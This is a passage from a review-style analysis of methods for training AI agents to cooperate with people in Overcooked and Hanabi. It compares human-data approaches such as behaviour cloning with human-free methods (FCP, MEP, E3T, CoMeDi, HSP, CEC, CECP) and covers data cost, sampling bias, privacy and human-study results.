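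Longer tasks cost more per game. Fifteen recordings of a half-hour task would take 15 person-hours, or about $290. Longer tasks also usually involve more decisions, so 15 recordings cover a smaller part of what people might do. Liang and colleagues had this coverage problem with the Multi-strategy Counter layout. In early experiments, they trained a partner model on artificial players and then fine-tuned the whole model on human games, which worked well on Counter Circuit but poorly on the new layout. They concluded that the new layout allowed more strategies and that they had too few games to cover them. Penalizing the model more heavily for moving away from what it had learned from artificial players largely fixed the poor performance, so the training method can make up for some missing data.

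Conventions add most to the amount of human play that must be collected, because a model needs many examples of each one to learn it. If a Hanabi technique comes up in one game in 500, 1,000 games contain about two examples and 100,000 games contain about 200. Dizdarević and colleagues fitted clones to the public two-player games and to the full set, which is about a hundred times as large as the public training portion. The clones fitted to the public games predicted 46% of the moves in held-out games, and those fitted to the full set predicted 67%. Even the full three-player set was too small for plain cloning, as clones fitted to it scored zero in about 71% of games with copies of themselves.

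Paying people to produce this much Hanabi data would be expensive. If a move takes ten seconds, which is only a guess, the two-player games amount to about 37,000 person-hours, or about $720,000 at the same hourly rate. Ordinary crowdworkers would also have to learn the conventions first. Dizdarević and colleagues could assemble the data because a community was already playing and its website saved the games. The cost of human data therefore depends heavily on whether people already do the task somewhere that records it.

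### Whose play the recordings contain

Carroll and colleagues removed pairs who earned less than roughly what one person could have earned alone. The cut-offs for a recording of about 1,200 steps ranged from 150 points in Coordination Ring to 280 in Asymmetric Advantages. They don't report how many pairs they removed. Their rule doesn't work for Forced Coordination, because one cook alone earns nothing there, yet they set a cut-off of 160 points, or eight soups, for that layout.

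If a pair does worse than one person would alone, the two may not have been trying, in which case removing them is reasonable. But they may also be beginners who kept getting in each other's way, and an agent needs to practice with such players. About half the participants in Liang and colleagues' user study described themselves as new to Overcooked. Suppose a filter removes a fifth of the people the agent will meet, a model reproduces the rest perfectly, and the agent plays as well as possible with those who remain. At worst, the agent earns nothing with the missing fifth and loses up to 20% of the highest possible return. The real loss would probably be smaller, because good and poor partners often call for similar responses.

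Crowdworkers aren't a cross-section of the public either. Strouse and colleagues recruited only US residents who had at least 20 approved studies and an approval rate of at least 95%, and the median participant was between 25 and 34. Liang and colleagues hope that this line of work will lead to robots that help elderly and disabled people, but 83% of their 80 participants were under 38 and only 6%, about five people, were 49 or older.

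These ages describe the people who tested the agents. None of the three Overcooked groups reports ages for the people whose games it used to fit clones. A narrow group of testers is also a problem for methods that use no human data, because a test on young crowdworkers can't reveal that an agent works badly with older people.

The Hanabi data is skewed toward experts. The average score is about 23 out of 25, and all the games follow the H-group conventions, a body of techniques that players on the site learn. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that players combine these techniques differently depending on their strength. That gives the data some variety, but a family playing at home would probably use none of the conventions.

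This data may also have been filtered in a way the paper doesn't describe. Three mistakes end a game of Hanabi with a score of zero, yet the lowest score among the 147,621 games is 1. Strong players rarely lose this way, but they almost certainly did at least once in this many games. Either someone removed the lost games or the website scores them differently.

Recordings of two people playing together may also be a poor guide to how a person plays with an agent. The game in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* runs at ten steps a second, and agents can act at every step, while people manage three or four actions a second. The researchers slowed their agents to match. Otherwise, people would have faced a partner much faster than any in recordings of human pairs, and they might have divided the work differently. One participant in Strouse and colleagues'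 test moved more slowly than their partners, and so preferred partners that would accept tomatoes and plates from them.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their clones predicted real people in the user study much less well than they predicted the proxy. Some of that gap may come from the change of partner and some from testing on new people, but the study can't separate the two. Carroll and colleagues propose to keep recording people playing with the current agent, which would remove the mismatch in partners. Each game would also cost half as much because only one person has to play, bringing each round of 25 four-minute games to about $32.

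The choice of clone adds another bias. Carroll and colleagues hand-picked a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training partner, so their expectation about scores shaped the test. Strouse and colleagues stopped training each clone when it scored highest with a copy of itself, and Dizdarević and colleagues also kept the version that scored highest this way. Selecting by score favors clones that coordinate well, even if a clumsier one would imitate the recorded players more closely. Dizdarević and colleagues then improved their proxies by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying from the clone. For the three proxies with a reported comparison, the share of human moves predicted correctly fell by three to eight percentage points. The team argues that the proxies remain humanlike, and similar rates of hinting support this, but they also say that only games with people can confirm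 it.

### Privacy

Strouse and colleagues mention "potential privacy concerns" as a reason to avoid human training data, but they don't say what these are. A log of arrow keys from a cooking game seems harmless, but their own test with people also collected demographic details and written comments, which are more personal. Dizdarević and colleagues withhold most of their games to stop researchers from tuning agents to the test partners, rather than for privacy.

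Play can still reveal something about the player. The 2026 study trained a classifier to read, from an agent's internal state, whether its artificial partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training. The classifier was then applied while the agent played with people. Those it classified as late-stage reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the relationship was loose. The agent had trained without human recordings. Avoiding human training data removes the need to store people's games before deployment, but it doesn't stop an agent from inferring things about its human partner. Both concerns would be more serious for a household robot, whose training data might show people in their own homes.

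### The designer's own bias

A researcher who builds artificial partners also chooses which kinds of players the agent is prepared for. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that selecting a diverse set of partners by hand is open to "researcher biases". In their population, for example, the player of average skill is a network saved when it reached half of its final reward. A person halfway to mastering the game may not make the same mistakes as that network.

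The bias can also come from how an algorithm defines variety. CoMeDi builds a population by selecting partners that score badly together, while discouraging partners that sabotage the game. On Multi-strategy Counter, its population never learned to use tomatoes. Liang and colleagues explain that a cook making onion soup and a cook making tomato soup can ruin a pot beyond recovery, so the algorithm avoids having both in the population. Of the nine agents they tested with people, the one trained with this population scored lowest. A generative model fitted to the same population didn't learn to use tomatoes either, since it had no examples.

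Numerical measures of diversity don't solve this problem. The 2026 study measured how much the actions of agents in a population would differ in the same situation. CoMeDi's population scored 0.43 and the study's own population scored 0.30, the lowest of the four compared. Yet the agent trained with the study's population did best with people, so choosing the population with the highest diversity score could have led a designer to the wrong agent. The result doesn't show that variety is useless, because the best agent had also trained on many kitchens.

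Artificial test partners can lack the same human habits that artificial training partners lack. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, one training population consists of 24 agents that earn extra rewards for combinations of game events that the researchers chose. The researchers tested the trained agents with 12 new partners built the same way. A human habit that none of these rewards encourages is likely to be missing from both groups. The study also tested the trained agents with people, which could reveal such an omission.

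Sampling bias is easier to correct because a researcher can often tell who is missing. If the recordings contain almost nobody over 50, the researcher can recruit older players, whose time is cheap at about $20 an hour. A designer who has never watched people play has no comparable list of missing behaviors. Strouse and colleagues concede that their method, like any other without access to human data, may produce poor partners if people approach a task in a way that its reward function doesn't capture. A few recorded games can reveal such a mismatch, even if they are too few to train a good clone.

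## Training against synthetic partners

Fictitious co-play (FCP) trains an agent with partners that started from different random seeds, some of them only partly trained and still making mistakes. Ordinary training produces this variety, so FCP needs no recordings of people and no list of the habits they might have. Strouse and colleagues found that people scored higher with an FCP agent than with a BCP agent, which is the main evidence that synthetic diversity can replace human data.

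### How FCP works

In its first stage, FCP trains N agents separately by self-play. Strouse and colleagues used N = 32. The agents share a network design and a learning algorithm and differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. Each agent trains for a billion steps, and the program saves a copy, or checkpoint, every 10 million steps. FCP keeps three checkpoints of each agent: the untrained one, the finished one, and the one whose reward was closest to half that of the finished agent. The resulting 96 partners stay frozen from then on.

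In the second stage, FCP trains a new agent as a best response to the 96 partners, drawing one at random for each game. The partners no longer learn, so when two cooks get in each other's way, only the new agent can change its behavior. The new agent's network has memory, so it can adjust to each partner during play.

Agents trained from different seeds learn different conventions. In Coordination Ring, both cooks can go clockwise or both can go anticlockwise, and a self-play agent settles on one direction. If the two are equally likely, the chance that all 32 agents settle on the same direction is about one in two billion. With four agents, it is one in eight. But if a convention turns up in only 2% of training runs, there is a 52% chance that none of the 32 agents uses it. If self-play never finds a convention, more seeds won't help.

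The checkpoints provide partners with different levels of skill. An untrained network acts more or less at random, and a half-trained one makes soup but not very well. Neither requires extra training, because every agent passes through these stages before it is fully trained.

### Why the unfinished partners matter most

To separate the two sources of variety, Strouse and colleagues trained a version of FCP with only the 32 finished partners. They also tried varying the width of the partners' networks and whether those networks had a memory. The table gives average deliveries per 540-step game across the five layouts. The mixed group in the second row consists of 60 new self-play agents of varied design, a third untrained, a third half-trained and a third finished.

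| Test partner | FCP | Without checkpoints | With varied networks | Varied networks, without checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Mixed self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Removing the checkpoints cut deliveries by more than half with the human proxy and by almost 90% with untrained partners. Varying the partners' networks helped only when the checkpoints were missing.

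Removing the checkpoints also cuts the number of partners from 96 to 32, but that doesn't explain the drop. In a separate test, FCP with only four seeds, and therefore 12 partners, still averaged 8.4 deliveries with the proxy. Twelve partners of mixed skill were much better for training than 32 experts. Raising the number of seeds from 4 to 32 added 2.2 deliveries, and raising it to 128 brought no clear further gain (10.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6). This plateau may be due more to the test than to the method. A single proxy has one set of habits, so tests with it can't detect much benefit from knowing more conventions.

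An agent that trains only with experts can leave part of the job to its partner, because the partner always does it. With an untrained partner, nobody does that part, and the pair delivers about one soup per game. FCP played a third of its training games with untrained partners, so it learned to keep working without a partner's help. FCP's results bear on a question Carroll and colleagues left open, whether a training partner has to resemble a person or only has to be unreliable. FCP outscored BCP when paired with the human proxy, even though BCP had trained with a clone fitted to games from the same collection as the proxy's and FCP had trained with no human data. The other two test groups give FCP an advantage, because they contain the kinds of agents it trained with.

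### The 2021 study with people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online and tested five types of agent: FCP, FCP without checkpoints, BCP, self-play, and population play, in which 32 agents train together in random pairs. All five used the same learning algorithm and network design. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four on each layout, with a different type of agent in each of the four. After every second game, people said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly.

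In the 2019 study, each person met only one type of agent, so a group with better players could have made its agent look better. Here the same people played with several types, and the statistical analysis accounted for differences in their skill. Participants earned ten cents per delivery, and their average bonus of $6.74 implies about 3.4 deliveries a game across all partners.

| Comparison | Deliveries | Stated preference |
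|---|---|---|
| FCP over BCP | t(1707) = 7.8, p < .001 | p = .047 |
| FCP over population play | t(1707) = 8.2, p < .001 | p = .011 |
| FCP over self-play | t(1707) = 12.3, p < .001 | p < .001 |
| FCP over FCP without checkpoints | t(797) = 14.4, p < .001 | p = .003 |

FCP had the highest average score, and on each layout it matched or outperformed BCP, population play and self-play. The checkpoints mattered with people, as they had in simulation.

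BCP beat self-play (t(1707) = 4.5, p < .001), as it had in 2019, but its number of deliveries did not differ significantly from that of population play. In 2019, BCP had also beaten PBT, a method similar to population play that used no human data and trained only three agents. Strouse and colleagues suspect that PBT's population was too small to stay diverse. If they are right, BCP's advantage over PBT was partly due to PBT's weakness.

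People's preferences favored FCP less strongly than the scores did. People only narrowly preferred FCP to BCP, and on Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination they sometimes preferred other agents to it. They also preferred BCP to population play (p = .003), although they delivered about as many soups with either. Training with a human clone may therefore give an agent habits that people like but that don't raise the score.

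Recordings of the games suggest why FCP scored well. It moved more than the other agents on every layout except Forced Coordination, and it spent 35% of its time moving, while people moved rarely. Strouse and colleagues take frequent movement as a sign of fewer collisions, and one participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck. An agent that does most of the cooking itself will also move a lot, but skill at working alone can't be the only reason for FCP's success. It did at least as well as the baselines on Forced Coordination, where neither cook can deliver anything alone.

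The agents also differed in how evenly they used the pots. On layouts with two pots, Strouse and colleagues measured a player's preference as the difference between the two pots' shares of that player's use, where 0 means equal use and 1 means using only one pot. People averaged 0.14 and FCP 0.11, which means that FCP used its preferred pot 55.5% of the time. The other agents strongly favored one pot, which makes an agent little help to a person who has started filling the other.

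### What the victory over BCP establishes

Since the agents shared a learning algorithm and a network design, the difference in scores must come from the training partners. But the partners differed in both number and kind. FCP trained with 96 artificial partners, while BCP trained with one human clone, fitted to less play per layout than the 2019 clones. Knott and colleagues had already got better results from 20 clones than from one. An agent trained with 96 clones, or with clones at several stages of fitting, might have scored as well as FCP. Strouse and colleagues suggest training an agent with several clones and testing it with people.

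BCP may also have been handicapped by a lack of initial training in self-play. Carroll and colleagues' agent needed this on most layouts, and Strouse and colleagues don't mention it. Their study shows that a varied synthetic population can beat a single clone built from a small amount of data, which is enough to decide between those two methods in Overcooked. But it doesn't show that human data adds nothing to a synthetic population. Strouse and colleagues propose combining FCP's diversity with BCP's humanlike play to produce an agent stronger than either.

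They also note that FCP needs a known, fixed reward function and that they tested it in only one game. Thirty-two seeds were enough for these kitchens, but a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population to cover its strategies. They suggest generating diversity automatically, for instance by adding a reward term that encourages partners to behave differently.

### Four ways to change the partners

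Later human-free methods share FCP's aim but vary the partners in different ways. MEP and E3T add randomness, CoMeDi searches for incompatible conventions, and HSP gives the partners other goals. Among the human studies of FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and HSP, only FCP's included a BCP agent for comparison. The later studies mostly show which synthetic partners work best and provide little evidence on whether they beat human data.

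#### MEP

*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* adds a bonus to the reward in FCP's first stage. Write π̄ for the average policy of the n agents in the population, so that π̄(a|s) is the average probability they give to action a in situation s. Each agent plays with a copy of itself and earns

R(s, a) − α log π̄(a|s),

so it gains more from an action that the population as a whole rarely takes in that situation. The weight α sets the size of the bonus. Over many games, this pushes up the entropy of π̄, a measure of how evenly the population spreads its choices over the available actions.

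Entropy of this kind can be equally high whether agents differ from one another or all act at random. If there are two actions, and one agent always goes left while another always goes right, the average policy is 50/50 and its entropy is log 2, or 0.69. If both agents instead flip a coin at every step, the entropy is the same, though neither has a strategy. Something like the second case seems to have happened on Counter Circuit. With the two largest values of α, the population's entropy was 1.791, just below the maximum for six actions, which is log 6, or 1.792. Agents with real strategies would be unlikely to average out so evenly. With α at 0.01, which Yu and colleagues later adopted as the recommended value, entropy rose modestly on four layouts and fell on Coordination Ring.

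In the second stage, MEP also ranks partners by how badly the new agent does with them and draws the difficult ones more often, rather than drawing all partners with equal probability. If the probability is proportional to rank in a population of 15, for example, the hardest partner comes up in 12.5% of games and the easiest in 0.8%. Yu and colleagues found no overall benefit from this in their own version of MEP. On Counter Circuit, scores with a human proxy were about 110 with equal weights and 97 with ranked ones, although ranking helped in one of the two starting positions on Asymmetric Advantages. Villin and colleagues had found that shifting the weights toward difficult partners helped a great deal, so the benefit probably depends on the population.

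The MEP researchers tested their agent with a proxy and with people on Mechanical Turk, and report that it was effective with both. They compared MEP with self-play, PBT, FCP and TrajeDi (which rewards a population for producing different sequences of play), but not with BCP. Yu and colleagues later had people play with both MEP and FCP. MEP earned 13 points more than FCP on Counter Circuit, which is less than the value of one soup. On the other four layouts, the two were within about 8 points, and each led on two. The entropy bonus may be worth having, but it made much less difference than the checkpoints did.

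#### E3T

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, start from the cost of MEP. On one graphics card, training an MEP agent for a single kitchen can take over 15 hours, and training a self-play agent takes less than one. They observe that MEP wants partners that are both competent and varied, and that one can get each property separately at almost no cost. The agent's own current policy is competent, and the policy with the highest entropy is simply a random one. E3T mixes them:

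π_partner = ε·π_random + (1 − ε)·π_agent.

The partner improves as the agent does, so E3T needs no population and no first stage.

Suppose ε is 0.3 and the agent's policy gives one move a probability of 1. The partner then makes that move with probability 0.75 and each of the other five with probability 0.05. An agent that trains with such a partner learns not to depend on perfect timing. It doesn't learn about other conventions, because the partner's errors at each step are independent of its errors at the next. If the agent has settled on going clockwise around the ring, its partner will take a given sequence of six steps in the other direction about once in 64 million attempts. FCP's partners, by contrast, include agents that go the other way for the whole game.

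E3T's second component partly makes up for this. A network uses the partner's recent moves to predict the probabilities of the partner's next move, which are passed to the agent. Since the prediction uses only the last few steps, it can be useful early in a game. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, another method, PACE, rewarded the agent for actions that helped it identify its partner, but the games were too short for the agent to form a reliable belief about the partner. Unlike E3T, PACE scored only about as well as a plain best response to the population.

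Yan and colleagues report that E3T matches or beats the population-based methods while training much faster. Their main comparison pairs E3T, self-play, PBT, FCP and MEP with artificial partners on the five layouts. It shows a clear saving in computation, but it includes no BCP agent and can't establish how the methods would rank with people.

E3T's predictor relies on observing the partner's actions. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) retrains FCP, E3T and a method with MEP's entropy bonus and ranked sampling in a setting where a player sees the other only at close range. The training procedures are unchanged, but an agent has less evidence for adapting to its partner.

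#### CoMeDi

Two agents can act differently in every situation and still fit together perfectly. One cook might walk to the pot by a slightly different route, for example. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore count two conventions as different only if players who follow them do badly together. Their method, CoMeDi, trains conventions one after another. Write J(π, π') for the reward that policies π and π' earn together. For each new policy π, CoMeDi finds the earlier policy π* that works best with it, and minimizes

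−J(π, π) + α·J(π, π*) − β·J_M(π, π*).

The first term rewards the new policy for playing well with itself, and the second penalizes it for playing well with π*.

With these two terms alone, a policy can get a low score with π* even if its way of cooking is the same. It might begin each game by putting a plate in an odd place, where a copy of itself will pick it up and any other partner will ignore it. If the plate is ignored, the policy can sabotage the game. The third term, J_M, prevents this. In what Sarkar and colleagues call mixed-play, the actions in the first part of the game come at random from π and π*, and then, without notice, π plays the rest with itself for a normal reward. J_M is the reward from that second part. A strange opening no longer proves that the partner is an outsider, so π lowers J_M if it responds with sabotage.

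A small game with two players on a beam shows the effect. Both players score if they land on the same spot, and a player who steps off ends the game with a large penalty. With β at 0, a player deliberately stepped off in 16% of games between players using different conventions, but with β at 0.5, nobody did. With β at 1, the new convention matched the old one exactly in 24% of games, so too much protection against sabotage reduces diversity.

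For the Overcooked agent, Sarkar and colleagues trained eight conventions and then one final agent, which learned through self-play and by imitating all eight. They tested it with 25 people in 40-second games and compared it with an agent trained by self-play, one trained by CoMeDi without mixed-play, and one trained on a population from ADAP, which rewards its members for acting differently in the same situation. They did not include FCP or BCP in the comparison.

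| Partner | Deliveries in Cramped Room | Deliveries in Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 4.72 | 3.68 |
| CoMeDi without mixed-play | 4.28 | 2.48 |
| ADAP | 3.36 | 2.24 |
| Self-play | 3.68 | 2.08 |

CoMeDi's lead over all three was significant on both layouts (p < .001), and people also rated it highest in Coordination Ring. The comparison with ADAP is less fair than it looks, because some members of ADAP's population never scored. FCP benefits from incompetent partners because its agent learns to respond to them, whereas an agent that imitates its population learns to behave like them.

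Sarkar and colleagues also claim that CoMeDi surpassed human-level performance. In Coordination Ring, it beat the average of 3.25 deliveries that people made with an expert human partner (p = .045). That average comes from one expert and eight other people, who played in person after trying all the agents, so it is weak evidence about human partners in general.

The BCP agent appears only in the simulations, where it and CoMeDi each played with a PBT agent. CoMeDi delivered more than BCP in Cramped Room (4.55 to 3.75), Coordination Ring (3.42 to 2.29) and Asymmetric Advantages (5.27 to 2.58). They were nearly equal in Counter Circuit (1.19 to 1.17), and BCP delivered much more in Forced Coordination (1.44 to 0.37). Sarkar and colleagues attribute some of the uneven results to conventions that happened to match.

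The study also shows roughly which conventions people use. A classifier compared situations from the human games with the eight conventions and found a clear match a little under half the time. In Coordination Ring, 20 of the 25 people mostly followed the first convention, which plain self-play finds, but no one kept to a single convention throughout. In Cramped Room, 16 people followed the fifth and eight followed the second. People therefore used only a few of the conventions, and a designer without human data couldn't have known in advance which ones.

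The final agent has no memory, so it sometimes broke a pattern that it and the person had established. It also coped badly when people didn't do the sensible thing. In Cramped Room, it might pick up an onion and leave the person to fetch a plate, then stand still holding the onion if the person didn't. All eight conventions were competent, so the agent had never trained with a partner that failed to do its part. FCP's untrained and half-trained partners provide that experience.

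#### HSP

In FCP, MEP, E3T and CoMeDi, competent partners try to score. Yu and colleagues designed a kitchen, Distant Tomato, to show that such partners don't cover everything a person might do. Onion soup and tomato soup earn the same reward, but the tomatoes are farther away. Every partner in FCP's population learned to cook only onions. When a person began a tomato soup, the FCP agent added onions to it, which made the soup worthless.

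Yu and colleagues' method, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), gives each training partner a private reward. The reward is a weighted count of events such as picking up an onion, putting it in a pot or delivering a soup, and each weight is chosen at random from a short list. Putting an onion in a pot might be worth −10, 0 or 10. The partner trains with an agent that pursues the normal score, and may become a cook that keeps filling pots but doesn't deliver soup. For the three onion-only kitchens in the study, the lists allow 216 combinations. Yu and colleagues trained 36 such partners, kept the 18 that behaved most differently, and added 18 partners from MEP, including early checkpoints.

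Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy, including a person's, some private reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium. The proof covers only people who don't adapt to their partner, and it allows a separate reward for every situation and action. HSP instead builds its rewards from a list of a dozen or so events, which can express far fewer preferences. It uses no recordings of people, but a researcher has to guess which events people care about.

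Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers aged 18 to 30 for the human study, over 90% of them new to Overcooked, and assigned 12 to each of five layouts. The volunteers played with the researchers' own agent and with FCP, MEP and TrajeDi agents. In the first stage they played freely and ranked the agents, and in the second they played 24 games, aiming for the highest score they could get. The researchers slowed the agents down because people in earlier trials had felt that they could contribute little beside a much faster partner. They tested no BCP agent with people and trained none for their simulations, where human clones served only as test partners. The table gives average scores from the second stage across both starting positions.

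| Layout | FCP | MEP | TrajeDi | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330 | 327 | 324 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | 183 | 188 | 181 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |
| Many Orders | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

(One of the scores for Asymmetric Advantages may be a copying error. For the second starting position, HSP and TrajeDi have the same average and the same standard deviation to the last digit.)

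HSP was clearly ahead on two layouts. On Counter Circuit, it passed more onions across the counter than the other agents and earned about one soup more than MEP. On Many Orders, which has three pots, HSP took 5.6 soups a game from the middle pot. The other agents took two or fewer from it and mostly used the pot in front of them. The four agents scored almost the same on the first two layouts in the table, and Yu and colleagues think all four had reached the highest possible score there.

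On Distant Tomato, the kitchen built to show HSP's advantage, HSP had the lowest average score of the four agents. With 12 people and standard deviations of about 60 to 80 points, the gap may be chance, but there is no sign of the large gain HSP had shown with a scripted partner that only cooked tomatoes. In that simulation, HSP scored 278 and the others between 16 and 23. People trying to score high had less reason to insist on tomatoes and could go along with an agent that preferred onions. HSP was still the only agent that added tomatoes to a half-filled tomato soup, about 1.4 times a game, and the volunteers commonly called it the best partner on that layout.

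## Varying the task or the partner's limits instead of collecting human play

Instead of varying the agent's partners in a fixed kitchen, as HSP and the other methods described so far do, researchers can keep self-play and vary the kitchen. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training one agent on many layouts might make it more robust. They also conjectured, more boldly, that because such an agent can't rely on a routine for one kitchen, self-play might force it to learn general ways of coordinating, and that these might be the ones people use.

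The bolder conjecture doesn't follow from the first, because an agent could learn to cook in any kitchen and still always walk clockwise around every counter.

### Self-play across generated kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested the idea with a method they call CEC. A program generates a new task m for each training game, and the agent plays it with a copy of itself. Write V(π, μ; m) for the expected return when policies π and μ play task m together. CEC maximizes

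E_{m∼M}[V(π, π; m)],

where M is the distribution of generated tasks. FCP instead keeps m fixed and averages over a population of partners μ.

The first experiment used a small game in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points while they occupy different green squares. On the standard board, both squares are equally far from both agents, so there are two equally good ways to divide them. The CEC agents trained on boards with random starting points and green squares, never on the standard board. Yet CEC agents from separate training runs scored 0.931 when paired on it, where an agent that always adapted perfectly would score 0.955. FCP agents did significantly worse on the standard board, although they had trained on it, and they failed once the squares moved. CEC probably succeeded because one way of dividing the squares is shorter on most random boards, so an agent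 learns to take account of where its partner is. CEC never earned a positive score unless the agent's network had a memory.

Jha and colleagues also tested a version with two added pink squares, so that the agents could occupy either the green pair or the pink pair. This raised the number of solutions from two to four. CEC's score fell by more than half, to 0.404 on the standard board and 0.446 on new ones, though Jha and colleagues call the reduction slight. CEC still beat the population-based agents, which scored 0.251 and 0.005.

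For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a program that generates kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts, removes everything else, and places an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving point where the cooks can reach them. It then adds a second set of these objects, picks starting positions for the cooks, and rotates the kitchen 90 degrees half the time. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10^17 kitchens, all solvable. The program discards any kitchen that has its objects in the same places as a standard layout, so CEC agents first encounter the standard layouts in testing. But they have already trained within the same walls, so the test is easier than one in a wholly unfamiliar kitchen.

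Each agent trained for 3 billion steps, which takes about five hours at the software's top speed of 10 million steps a minute. CEC agents from separate runs averaged about 131 points when paired on the five standard layouts. Self-play, FCP and E3T agents scored lower in the same kind of test, even though they had trained on these layouts. FCP and E3T agents scored nothing on 100 other new kitchens. When Jha and colleagues gave copies of a CEC agent another 100 million steps of self-play on one standard layout, the copies improved there but got worse in other kitchens.

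Maps of where the agents walked in Counter Circuit show that self-play agents followed a fixed route, clockwise in one run and counterclockwise in another, and used at most one pot. A CEC agent moved around the whole kitchen and spent most of its time near the pots, onions, plates and serving point.

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people through Prolific, an online recruitment service. Half played Counter Circuit and half played Coordination Ring. Each person played 200-step games with each type of agent, in random order. CEC scored significantly higher than FCP (p < .001) and also did better than self-play, but E3T scored highest. E3T had the advantage of training on the test layouts, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the CEC agents with extra training on those layouts also scored below E3T.

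People liked the CEC agents more than the agents' scores would suggest, rating them the best partners across seven questions. The version with extra training received significantly higher ratings than E3T (p < .01). CEC agents also collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues think the agents readily give way and go along with a person's plan, which lowers the score when the plan is poor.

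The study shows that varied kitchens can be at least as useful as FCP's varied partners, but it didn't include a BCP agent, so it doesn't show how CEC compares with an agent trained on human data. The CEC agents might also have improved with more training, because their scores were still rising on every layout when training stopped.

CEC draws its kitchens at random, although the agent may learn more from some than from others. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) compares choosing training layouts by the agent's return with choosing them by regret, an estimate of how far its score falls short of the best possible. Choosing by return led to better scores with human proxies on all five test layouts. Regret is hard to estimate in a cooperative game, where a low score may be the partner's fault.

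### Adding varied partners to varied kitchens

Jha and colleagues also varied kitchens and partners at the same time by training E3T agents across generated kitchens with a partner whose policy was half random. Playing together on the standard layouts, these agents averaged only 28 points, compared with 131 for plain CEC. Jha and colleagues suspect that the combination of noisy partners and changing kitchens made learning too hard for a network of that size in the time available.

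*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* presents a more successful combination, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). It trains in two stages, like FCP, but uses generated kitchens in both. In the first stage, several agents train separately by self-play across the kitchens, as in CEC. Six agents and their early, middle and late checkpoints form the partner population, which then stays frozen.

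In the second stage, a new agent trains as a best response to this population. Each game places it in a generated kitchen with a partner drawn from the population, so it has to cope with an unfamiliar kitchen while working out what kind of partner it has.

To make this easier, the agent also learns to predict what will happen next. Its network condenses the game so far into a list of numbers, z_t. From z_t and the agent's own action a_t, a second part of the network predicts the next state s_{t+1}. The prediction loss is

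L = E[−log p(s_{t+1} | z_t, a_t)],

and the agent maximizes

E_{m∼M, μ∼P}[V(π, μ; m)] − λL,

where P is the partner population and λ sets the weight of the prediction loss. Suppose the partner is standing at a pot with an onion. To predict how many onions the pot will hold at the next step, the network has to anticipate whether the partner will drop its onion in. The loss therefore rewards the network for keeping track of the partner's habits as well as the kitchen's rules. When the researchers removed it, the agents' cross-play scores fell clearly.

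The trained agent's behavior depends on its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the agent holds an onion, the upper pot needs one more onion, and the nearer right-hand pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot, presumably because the partner will bring the other onion. With a poorly trained partner, it more often walks to the upper pot and completes that soup itself.

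### Conventions that survive a change of kitchen

The CECP researchers also used a foraging game to test the bolder half of the 2019 conjecture. Two agents move around a grid with two goals and earn a reward only if both reach the same goal and stay there. CEC agents trained with the goals in many different places, and they did well when the goals moved somewhere new. But their scores dropped when they played with agents from other training runs. When both the goal positions and the partners were new, CEC agents earned about half as much as CECP agents.

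Varying the task didn't stop self-play from producing conventions. A rule such as "meet at the left-hand goal" works almost wherever the goals are, so an agent that has learned it gains nothing by giving it up. Changing the board can break a convention that depends on particular squares, but not one that works across boards. In Jha and colleagues' game with green and pink squares, CEC did much worse when there were more solutions to choose from, which fits this explanation.

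Conventions survived in the kitchens too. The CECP researchers found that when agents in the partner population held an onion in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, some preferred to go up, starting a clockwise lap, and others preferred to go right, starting a counterclockwise one. Carroll and colleagues had observed that people don't consistently prefer either direction. Because the agents disagreed with one another, they can't all have learned the human way of coordinating.

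Task variety may still make conventions less rigid. On the study's diversity measure, partners trained across kitchens scored 0.245 in Coordination Ring and FCP's partners scored 0.384, but the two populations were almost equal when averaged over all five layouts. CECP trains its final agent with partners that still follow different conventions.

### The study with 73 people

The researchers recruited 73 people, aged 19 to 72, and randomly assigned each to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Each person played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE had trained on the assigned layout, while CEC and CECP had not. CECP had a significantly higher average return than all the others. People also rated it the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

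This is strong evidence for CECP as a human-free method, since it beat agents that had trained on the very layout in the test. It is also the best evidence that varying both kitchens and partners works better with people than varying kitchens alone. (CECP also adds the prediction loss, though, so the comparison with CEC doesn't separate the effect of the partners from the effect of the loss.)

None of the six agents was human-anchored, so the study doesn't show that human data is unnecessary. It leaves open how a BCP agent would have compared with CECP, and whether adding human play to CECP would improve it. The researchers could have trained a BCP agent with one of the clones they had fitted to the 2019 recordings, but they report no such agent. They also left out E3T, which had outscored CEC with people in Jha and colleagues' study.

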